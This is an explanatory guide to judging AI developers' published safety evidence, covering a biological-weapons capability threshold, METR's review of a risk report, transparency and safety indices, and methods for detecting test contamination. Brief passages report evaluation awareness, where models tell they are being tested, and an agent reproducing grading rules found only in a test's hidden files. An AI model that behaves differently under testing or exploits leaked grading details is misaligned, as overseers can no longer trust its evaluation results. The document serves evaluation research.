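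A model crosses the CB-2 threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the rare, world-leading specialists that such a weapon would otherwise require. The Next Web reports that the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors. Anthropic wrote in its *Claude Fable 5* card of June 2026 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors, and it considers Mythos 5.1 modestly more capable. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the new threshold, but under the old wording it might well have had to conclude the opposite. The new threshold may describe the real obstacle better, but "does not cross" does not mean that the model gives experts little help.

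Mythos 5.1 did well on two of Anthropic's automated tests. This did not change the conclusion, because Anthropic regards doing well on such tests as necessary but not sufficient for crossing the threshold. In one test, the model studied a set of RNA sequences with measured scores, predicted the scores of others and designed new sequences. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics graded the results and had given the same task to 57 skilled people since 2018. Over eight attempts, the model predicted better than at least 90% of them, and on design it passed the 75th percentile, the mark Anthropic had set for notable ability. It also passed the mark on a test about the protein shells of viruses.

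The conclusion therefore rests mainly on the judgments of people who worked with the model. The biology experts gave it a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4, the score for help comparable to a world-leading expert's. Participants found that it offered overoptimistic plans, made errors that only a specialist would catch and seldom produced new ideas. Anthropic does not state how many scores of 4 would have changed its conclusion.

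One exercise gave contrary evidence. Five biologists, two of them plant-disease specialists, were each paired with an expert in using language models to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the non-specialists', and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic accepts that the non-specialists largely overcame their lack of expertise. The evidence is weak because there were only five teams and the task was defensive, but it bears directly on whether the model can replace rare experts.

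Another weakness is the version tested. Anthropic writes in its summary of findings that it ran all the evaluations on the final model, but later says that the expert exercises generally used an earlier helpful-only version. It suspects that the faults it considers disqualifying are somewhat worse in that version, and says this modestly lowers its confidence. Part of Anthropic's argument is also that the new model has not overcome the weaknesses of Mythos 5, but in June it called its CB-2 judgement of Mythos 5 "much less clear" than its judgements of earlier models.

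*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, posted on LessWrong, reaches the same conclusion as Anthropic but criticises the evidence. The reviewers thought fewer than ten experts might have taken part, and they were most concerned that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of its conclusion. They also suspected weak elicitation in the RNA test, where the model could use about $50 of tokens while the humans had two to three hours of highly paid time. That objection matters less because the model already did better than most of the humans and the conclusion does not depend on the test.

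After this reading, an assessor might write: "Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. This judgment rests mainly on a few experts who used an earlier, possibly weaker version, and Anthropic reports no outside check." This summary is more accurate than "Anthropic found no danger" and fairer than "Anthropic hid the danger".

### Two checklists for reporting

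STREAM, published in August 2025, is a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society while writing it. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, and some apply only to certain kinds of test.

| Group | Criteria | What the assessor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test relates to, the scores that would rule it in or out, and a sample question |
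| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and type of questions, who or what graded the answers, and checks on the grading |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact version, the active safeguards, and the prompts, tools and budgets |
| Performance | 3 | Averages or best scores, the margin of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Who the human participants were and how they did, or why there were none |
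| Interpretation | 5 | The overall conclusion, what would disprove it, forecasts, time for review, and disagreements |

A model card gets one point, half a point or zero for each criterion. The information must be in the card itself, so a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper doesn't count. The developer can leave out sensitive details without losing points if an independent body has seen them and provides a statement about them.

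When Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the three cards from 2025, Anthropic's best-reported test at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria, OpenAI's met 11 of 20, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one developer, so the developers could improve a good deal by copying one another. No developer gave a sample question. All three graders had helped write the standard, but they sent their scores to the companies for comment before publishing.

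A high STREAM score does not mean that a model is safe. A developer could get one by thoroughly describing a bad test, or by reporting in full that its model is dangerous. The standard also leaves out uplift studies and red teaming, in which experts probe a model for dangerous behaviour. Anthropic's conclusion about novel weapons rests mostly on that kind of evidence, so an assessor would have to adapt the criteria to evaluate it.

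*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents an online tool that gathers published results from many sources. The tool shows which settings needed to repeat a test are missing, where the documentation has gaps, who reported the result, and whether different results are comparable. It also traces each score to the exact test used. For example, it traces a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" to a particular 500-problem version.

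The tool covers 5,816 models and more than 100,000 results. About 96.5% of the results lack at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them, and 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs have results from only one party. When several organisations measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold about half the time. The tool depends on databases compiled by others, so a setting may be missing because nobody copied it from the original report. It is most useful for finding a second measurement of a score before relying on the first. STREAM is better for judging a developer's account of a dangerous-capability test.

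### Biology tests since 2025

In June 2025, Ho and Berg reviewed eight developers' biology tests and found no published information about such tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. The other four developers' most common tests were public question-and-answer benchmarks, and models had beaten human experts on most of them. The less familiar tests were often impossible to interpret. In one of Anthropic's trials, for example, people using only the internet scored 25% on average, and Anthropic treated a fivefold improvement as a sign of significant additional risk. That improvement would mean a score of 125%, but Anthropic had not said whether scores could exceed 100%.

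None of the tests involved practical laboratory work, although sceptics argue that a lack of hands-on skill and access to equipment stops amateurs. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic's extra precautions were largely justified, because the tests did not rule out that possibility.

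Some of this has improved, at least at Anthropic. For the RNA test, it published the token budget, the number of attempts and the human results. The test uses unpublished data, so the model cannot have memorised the answers. Anthropic also published the scale its experts used to rate uplift. But the older tests have become even less informative. The VCT was not yet saturated in 2025, but Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on it, compared with an average of about 0.22 for human experts. The tests listed in the 2026 card still include no laboratory work.

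In *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, SecureBio accepts that uplift studies of biological tasks would be the strongest evidence, but argues that cheaper tests are still useful as weaker evidence. SecureBio designs such tests, so it has an interest in defending them, though its ranking agrees with Ho and Berg's.

Evidence has also started to come from actual misuse. In September 2026 Anthropic published a 154-page report with case studies of scientists who had used its models to develop biological weapons, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*. Such cases show that some people with scientific training do try to use models this way, but they aren't enough to establish how much uplift the models gave.

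### METR's review of a risk report

In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), the evaluator METR checked one chapter of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in much the way described here, but with access to non-public material. Anthropic had claimed there was a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It reasoned that automation of AI research would be an early sign of automation in other fields, and that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace even Anthropic's entry-level researchers.

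Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of its automated tests of this ability, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 45%, they would all have answered "Unlikely", and the result would have looked reassuring even though 45% is not a very low chance.

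Five employees initially gave a different answer from the rest, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR objected that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a negative one. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. METR also noted that Anthropic had asked in the survey about abilities "we don't expect to see", which could have nudged people towards low answers.

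METR considered other problems more serious than the wording or the small sample. Its own earlier experiments had made it doubt that people can judge AI's effect on their work. Anthropic had given no real argument that AI research would be automated before, say, weapons research. Anthropic had also considered only full automation, though progress could speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments and humans only chose the direction.

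METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. So a report's conclusion can be right even if its evidence is weak. Anthropic could not have had the evidence from public use when it was deciding whether to release the model.

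METR was not fully independent in this review because Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR wants to limit such rights to redactions in future. As far as is known, Anthropic responded with corrections rather than a rebuttal. METR wrote a second version of its review, expecting Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. That version kept the more serious criticisms.

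By September 2026 Anthropic had changed its argument. In the Mythos 5.1 card, it asks whether the model could replace its researchers, including senior ones, and whether AI has doubled the pace of its progress. The second question covers the possibility that AI speeds up progress without full automation. Anthropic answers no to both. But its most important evidence on the first question is still the impression of its own staff, this time from daily use and with no count of answers, and it has redacted many of the measurements behind its second answer. In November METR estimated a speed-up of roughly 1.9-fold for a later internal model. If that figure measures the same thing as Anthropic's twofold limit, the model was already close to the limit.

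## How to compare developers' disclosure and safety practices

Reading one model card closely doesn't show whether its developer does better or worse than others, and reading more cards helps less than one might expect. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, on the blog Free Systems, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 model and system cards, totaling about 476,000 words, and tried to fit the useful parts of each release onto something the size of a Pokémon card.

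The cards differ in content as well as length. Some consist mostly of capability scores and others mostly of safety tests, and developers often run tests that nobody else uses. Even when two developers report the same benchmark, they may have used different questions, tools or amounts of reasoning. When developers replace benchmarks that have become too easy, readers lose the comparison with older models. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, makes models' behaviour harder to compare than their abilities.

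Researchers who build an index avoid part of this problem by asking the same questions about every company. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on their safety practices more broadly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the promises in 12 companies' safety frameworks. The three teams made different choices at nearly every step of their assessments.

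### Building an index

The first step is to choose indicators, which are questions that the available evidence can answer. Wan and colleagues use 100: 34 on what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use afterwards. Important questions may be left out because there isn't enough evidence to answer them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, acknowledges that it can't assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. Companies can also score higher for agreeing with the people who made the index. The institute counts whether a company answered its survey, and whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A company could reject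 that call and still test its models carefully.

Each indicator needs a scoring rule precise enough that two people scoring independently would reach the same answer. Under the transparency index's old rules, a company could earn a point for describing its model as capable of "text generation". Since 2025, it must list the capabilities it specifically optimised in the later stages of training. Some rules are still generous. A company that doesn't know how much energy its training used can earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier that does know, which is fair to the company but leaves outsiders without the figure.

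The assessor should set a cut-off date for evidence and search the same way for every company. The most common error is missing relevant information. For six companies, Wan and colleagues ran an AI agent alongside their human searchers. On average, the agent found relevant information that the humans had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that the humans had found on 8. The agent did best with policies scattered over many web pages, while the humans did better with long technical documents. The agent also returned irrelevant material, so experts had to check everything it found.

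Having two people score the same companies independently helps show whether the scoring rules are clear. Two members of the transparency team independently scored all 1,300 pairs of company and indicator, and agreed on 89.4% of them. Companies earned about 31% of the points in this first round, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree about 57% of the time, so the rules made the scorers agree more often than they would have by chance. Stelling and colleagues had one researcher score each part and two others review the scores. This takes less work, but a reviewer who has seen the first score may be influenced by it.

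Companies should then get a chance to reply. In 2025 their replies, along with a few corrections for consistency, raised the average transparency score by 9.71 points and AI21 Labs' score by 19. Most of the gain presumably came from evidence that the scorers had missed or misunderstood. But a company has no reason to point out mistakes that raised its score, so this step favours companies that reply. Publishing the scores from before and after the replies would let readers see how much the replies changed them.

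The choice of weights can change a ranking even when the evidence is undisputed. Wan and colleagues weight every indicator equally, so a company gets as many points for disclosing the water used in training as for publishing its risk tests. A buyer might care only about the ten indicators on risks and on measures to reduce them. On those ten, IBM would still come first, with 9 points. Writer, which makes AI for businesses, would fall from second place overall to sixth, with 4. OpenAI would rise from seventh to joint second with Anthropic, with 7 each. Any ranking is worth recalculating with a few sensible sets of weights, and only the differences that hold under all of them are worth reporting.

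Finally, the team should publish its evidence and disclose its interests. Stelling and colleagues published their reasoning for all 780 scores, with a quotation where there was one, so readers who disagree with a score can change it and recalculate. They also disclosed that SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. The Future of Life Institute publishes the evidence it gave its reviewers but keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

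### The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index

The average score in 2025 was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last at 14 each.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Who prepared the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | Company |
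| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | Index team |
| Google | 47 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | 32 | Index team |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | Not scored | 26 | Index team |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | Index team |
| Midjourney | Not scored | 14 | Index team |
| xAI | Not scored | 14 | Index team |

Wan and colleagues also give Anthropic's score as 43 and Meta's as 28 in one passage, but the published average matches scores of 46 and 31 instead. Any index's arithmetic is worth checking before its scores are quoted.

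Companies disclosed least about the data, computing power and other inputs used to build their models. They earned an average of 27% of the points for inputs, compared with 46% for the model itself and 49% for its use. IBM earned all 34 points for inputs, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability tests, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Only three published evidence that their measures against those risks worked, and none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions.

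Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored best. Business customers take on some of a model's risks when they build on it, so they have more reason than ordinary users to ask how it was made. Frontier companies scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, an article by the index's authors, attributes the differences mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, noting that companies under similar pressures disclose very different amounts.

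The 2025 edition covers the flagship models of May 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, and no 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026. Wan and colleagues expected scores to rise in the next edition because the EU now requires summaries of training data. The current figures need a date when they are used to describe companies today.

### Did transparency really fall by 17 points?

Most of the fall in the index's average score comes from changes in which companies it covered. The 2024 average covered 14 companies and the 2025 average covered 13, but only nine appeared in both years. The average for those nine fell by about 6 points, from about 55 to 49. The four newcomers averaged 21.5, which lowered the 2025 average further.

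The index team also changed how it gathered evidence. In 2024 every company had to submit its own report. In 2025 only seven did, and the team prepared the other six from public information. The companies' own reports averaged 54 points and the team's averaged 25, partly because a company can include previously unpublished facts in its report. The seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years averaged 56 in 2024 and 54 in 2025.

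That comparison probably understates the decline, because it leaves out Anthropic and Mistral, and a company that stops writing a report may also have become less open. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the index's own website, reports that 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. The average changed little because IBM and Writer's combined gain of 47 points offset most of the other five companies' combined loss of 60.

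The indicators also changed. Only 9 of the 100 stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team made several of the others stricter. A company could therefore lose points even if it still disclosed everything it had disclosed before.

The clearest evidence of a decline comes from comparing one company's answers to the same question in different years. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. An assessor could safely write that seven of the nine companies scored in both years scored lower in 2025, when the test was harder, and that some stopped publishing particular facts, but the evidence doesn't show that transparency fell by 17 points.

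### Expert grades: the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published the Summer 2026 edition of its index in July 2026. Its staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. The staff sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven reviewers then each graded the domains closest to their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get the overall grade, on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A.

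| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
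| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The numerical scores are safer to quote than the letter grades. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is a C in the institute's table but a C+ in its text. Letter grades can also exaggerate small differences, since Alibaba Cloud passes and xAI fails with scores only 0.22 points apart.

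Grades were lowest for existential safety, which covers companies' plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities. Reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier pledges to pause development if their models came close to danger thresholds. Experts can notice this kind of change, which a yes-or-no question about whether a company has a safety framework may miss.

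The drawback of expert judgement is that readers have to trust the experts. For current harms, the institute gave the reviewers benchmark results, lawsuits and reported incidents, and let them decide how much each should count. Z.ai came out well ahead of Meta, which one reviewer called notorious for its record on children's safety. That ranking may be right, but a company with more users will attract more complaints even if its models are equally safe, so incidents are hard to compare without knowing how many users each company has.

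The choice of experts can also affect the grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share significant concerns about advanced AI. A panel that considered such risks remote might have graded existential safety differently, or left it out. The panel's evidence is still useful, but its members' views are a reason to look at the domain grades before the overall one.

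Yes-or-no scoring is easier to check and repeat, but expert grading can account for quality. An assessor with limited time should probably use yes-or-no questions for facts, such as whether a company published a whistleblowing policy, and ask experts only about matters of judgment, such as whether the policy would protect whistleblowers.

### Scoring what companies promise

Stelling and colleagues used a method between these two. They scored each safety framework on 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest standard, and decided themselves how much weight each criterion would carry. They scored firm commitments higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The criteria came from a proposal that adapts risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

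Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and OpenAI was second with 33%. G42 scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, so the percentages are more useful for comparing companies than for deciding whether a company's practices are adequate.

A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where a company could reach 75% by copying others but the median was 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, for example. A company can't easily argue that a commitment is impractical when a competitor has already made it. But on some criteria there was almost nothing to copy. For example, no company scored above 10% for having a process to discover kinds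 of risk that nobody has identified yet.

Meta finished one point ahead of Google DeepMind in Stelling and colleagues' scoring but well behind it in the AI Safety Index. Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored only the frameworks, and that Meta's contained firmer commitments on modelling threats and monitoring released models. A one-point difference is also too small to mean much when the scoring involves judgement. Agreement between the two rankings of frameworks is weaker evidence than agreement between independent rankings would be, because the institute took its framework indicators from SaferAI and also used SaferAI's evidence. The scores are also partly out of date, because they cover Anthropic's framework of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026.

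### Hundreds of thousands of cards on Hugging Face

All three indices cover only well-known companies. On Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing open models, most contributors are individuals, and researchers have to use software to count documentation. *Responsible AI in the OSS*, by Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, examined 456,545 usable projects from June 2024. About 15.9% documented some evaluation of the model, and 2.2% its risks or limits.

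Such percentages depend heavily on what researchers count. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected 461,181 model cards from the same site a month later. They found a risk section in 14% of the cards, but about 85% of those sections contained no real information, usually because developers had left the template's placeholder text in place. Only about 2% of all cards had real risk information, which is close to the other team's figure. Many of those sections were copies, and removing the duplicates left 2,672 cards, or 0.6%. Counting every card with a risk section therefore gives a total more than 20 times as high as counting only those with real, non-duplicate information.

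Chakraborti and colleagues then asked which developers document risks. Among 7,092 models with enough information to analyse, those with a documented evaluation had about 2.5 times the odds of also documenting risks, after adjustment for differences such as model and team size. But among 789 models on a popular leaderboard, the more accurate ones were less likely to document risks. An increase of one standard deviation in accuracy, a typical gap between models, was associated with 53.4% lower odds. For a model with the group's average 8.7% chance of documenting risks, that would mean a drop to about 4%.

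The researchers suspect that competing for a high rank draws developers' attention away from risks, but their data show only an association. Only about 69 of the 789 models had any risk documentation, and the analysis covered only models with public training data, so the study is weak evidence about frontier companies. It does show that an assessor shouldn't assume that a developer who builds good models also documents them carefully.

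### Do higher scores mean safer companies?

An obvious objection to all these rankings is that they measure documentation rather than safety, and the transparency index offers some support for it. Reports written by companies scored about twice as high as those written by the index's own team, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend considerably on how much effort a company puts in. They also note that almost every IBM disclosure follows the format of the examples they supplied. IBM's strong answers don't establish that its models are safer than Anthropic's or Google's.

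Effort explains only part of the difference between companies that wrote their own reports and those that didn't. Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators that require something public, such as open weights or a change log, which the team could have found without help. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points out of 6 and the others 3.5, so the first group was also more open in ways unrelated to filling in a report. Effort can also produce real disclosure. In the 2024 edition, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

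The Future of Life Institute uses benchmark results and incidents to try to measure safety. But it acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises open-weight models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. This is fair as far as safeguards are concerned, since a company can't control a model that others run. But it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the safety framework it promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. Developers of open-weight models can also score highly on transparency, as IBM and AI21 Labs did.

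Stelling and colleagues concede that they scored whether a commitment exists, not whether it is well designed or kept. They give the example of xAI, which promised in its framework to share evaluation results but did not publish a model card for Grok 4. They argue that because they chose practices companies ought to document publicly, a low score means the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management.

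The transparency index and the AI Safety Index rank the eight companies they have in common in a similar order, with a rank correlation of about 0.79, where 1 would mean the same order. This agreement doesn't show that the companies do what they say, because both indices rely largely on what companies publish. A company that writes good documents would do well in both even if it didn't follow those documents. The risks developers write about can also differ from what goes wrong. Rao and colleagues compared risk sections with 869 recorded AI incidents and found that developers paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, which are common in the incidents.

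Indices may still improve safety by pressuring companies. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions. But Tegmark has an interest in saying so, and xAI didn't answer the 2026 survey after answering earlier ones.

A ministry or a large customer can make a contract depend on a supplier's answers, which the makers of an index often can't do. If a supplier scored zero for testing risks before release, the customer can ask for the test results. The response shows whether the supplier only failed to disclose its testing or has no test results at all, which is a safety problem.

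## What published datasets let outsiders check

When a developer shares a model's test results, outsiders still have to decide how far to believe them. Three kinds of dataset help them decide: the model's training data, the test questions, and the raw results, which record the model's answer to each question and the mark it got.

An assessor who has the training data can find out what the model had a chance to learn, including whether the data contained the test questions. Having the questions lets the assessor judge whether they are relevant to the danger being assessed, look for mistakes in the answer key and run the test on other models. Having the raw results lets the assessor recalculate the score, separate refusals from wrong answers and see whether a few questions largely determine the total. An assessor who has only the questions and the raw results can confirm that a model got 80%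 right, but can't tell whether the questions were in its training data.

### Training data: everything, a summary or nothing

| What the developer publishes | Hazardous content | Personal data | Test questions in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole corpus | Anyone can search for it and count it | Anyone can search for names, addresses and health details | Anyone can search for copies of any public test |
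| A legal summary | Broad sources, and the developer's account of its filtering | Whether the developer trained on its users' data | At best a hint, if a named source hosts the test |
| Nothing | Clues from the model's answers | Clues, if the model recites private details | Indirect tests of the model |

An assessor who searches a fully open corpus may find a passage on growing viruses, but the passage could come from an ordinary textbook, and its presence doesn't show that the model learned it. The summaries that the EU and California require are much less useful. An assessor can learn from them that a developer scraped a code-sharing site, but can't look up any of the pages.

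Most developers publish little about their data, even in summary. Wan and colleagues asked 13 companies about the size, languages and subjects of their data, whether any outsider had access to it, and whether outsiders could replicate it. On average, companies earned 15% of the points for these questions, and eight earned none. Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI did not explain in their privacy policies whether they remove a user's data from the training corpus when the user asks them to delete it.

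According to Stanford HAI, IBM alone both gave enough detail for outsiders to replicate its training data and let an outside body examine the data directly. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM names its five largest public datasets, its four suppliers of licensed data and the models that generated its synthetic data. Licensing restrictions prevent IBM from distributing the corpus, but it links to the public datasets, so an assessor can download and search much of the data its Granite models were trained on. The audit firm Schellman had access to all the data while certifying IBM against ISO 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI.

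These disclosures still leave gaps. IBM estimates that 7% of its documents are code and 40% concern finance and business, but it made these estimates before deciding how heavily to use each source, so they describe what IBM collected rather than what the model was trained on. IBM filters out malware, abusive language and websites known for harmful content, but none of its eight processing steps specifically targets information about weapons.

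### Nobody adequately reports overlap

Train-test overlap means that test questions, or close copies of them, are in the training data. None of the 13 companies earned the point for disclosing it, not even IBM. To earn the point, a company must report the overlap for every capability test whose score it publishes and explain how it measured the overlap. IBM had published a score of 89.73 on HumanEval, a set of public programming problems, but it told the index team that it had not measured overlap for Granite 3 and would do so for Granite 4.

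Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, had found somewhat more disclosure. Developers had disclosed information about overlap between training and test data for nine of 30 models, releasing the training data for four and publishing overlap statistics for the other five. The two studies used different rules and looked at different models, so their results don't show a decline in disclosure.

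When test questions leak into a model's training data, the model looks more dangerous than it is on a test of hazardous knowledge and safer than it is on a safety test. IBM holds back any model that averages below 0.8 on AttaQ, a safety test whose prompts are public. Granite-3.0-8B-Instruct scored between 0.81 and 0.87 in the test's seven categories. Outsiders can rerun the test, but without a figure for how much the training data overlaps with the prompts, they can't rule out that the model was trained on them.

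### Searching a corpus for the test

When the training data is available, the usual way to check it for test questions is text matching. Software slides a window of fixed length along each test question and looks for the same run of tokens in the training data. *Tmax* (2026), which presents a recipe for training agents that work in a computer's command line, used windows of 13 tokens and found no overlap between its training tasks and two public tests. A shorter window catches more partial copies but also more stock phrases. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open-source models, used eight tokens instead of its tool's default of five. It extended each match token by token, gave more weight to rare wording, and then removed the matching documents.

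They acknowledge that this search can't find a question that someone has paraphrased or translated. *IronLLM* (2026), which presents a set of small models for robots, therefore also searched the models' fine-tuning data by meaning. It counted an example as a copy only if the example both meant the same as the test question and asked for the same thing, because two independently written questions on the same topic are not overlap.

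### Looking for overlap without the corpus

A model's output sometimes reveals that it was trained on a test's questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an experiment on four open base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions in the test, in order and with their answers, although none of them was in its input. In one case it reproduced the typo "examble".

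A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and its reference answer. By that measure, 96.3% of HumanEval, 80.1% of the school mathematics test GSM8K and 34.6% of the science test GPQA had leaked to ERNIE. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the figures were 9.1%, under 1% and zero. When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first to last among the four models.

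The lower figure understates ERNIE's true ability, because the model could surely have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. A low leak rate doesn't prove that the data is clean, since a model may have learned from a question without being able to recite it. The method also suits open base models better than a company's chatbot, which normally stops when it has answered.

An agent's output can show a related sign when it includes grading rules that appear only in a test's hidden files. In the same study, this happened on 9 of 63 tasks with Kimi K3.1 Pro and on 1 of 63 with the older Kimi K3. On a task to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checked. A musician might guess those ranges, so the difference between the two models is stronger evidence than this example.

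Other methods look for statistical traces of memorisation, and they raise false alarms. One checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a test's published question order than to a shuffled one, as it might if it had memorised the file. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) applied this to 12 combinations of model and test and got two positive results. One arose because the test groups its questions by microscope slide, which makes the published order naturally more predictable. Another method hides part of a question and has the model fill it in. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), three frontier models recovered the hidden text far less often for new questions than for old public ones, but the researchers suspect that patterns in some new questions also helped the models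 guess. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) warns that such signals can be weak in modern models and can change with small changes of wording.

### Writing new questions to match the old ones

An assessor who can't find out what a model was trained on can still measure whether familiarity with a dataset's published questions raises its score. The assessor writes new questions of the same kind and difficulty and compares the model's scores on the two sets, which requires only black-box access.

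*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automated this for mathematics. A language model turned each public problem into a template, a program that picks new values, and a program that computes the answer. The answer program had to reproduce the original problem's known answer before it could be used. Sixteen frontier models averaged 84.46% on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. They averaged 70.25% on new versions of the same problems, and every model's score fell.

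The rewriting might have made the problems harder, so Cheng and colleagues used the same procedure on two other tests. Scores hardly changed on GSM8K, which is widely circulated but easy, or on Beyond-AIME, which is hard but less widely used. They conclude that the models were familiar with specific AIME problems. The controls support this, though the new values could by chance have made some of the 30 AIME problems harder.

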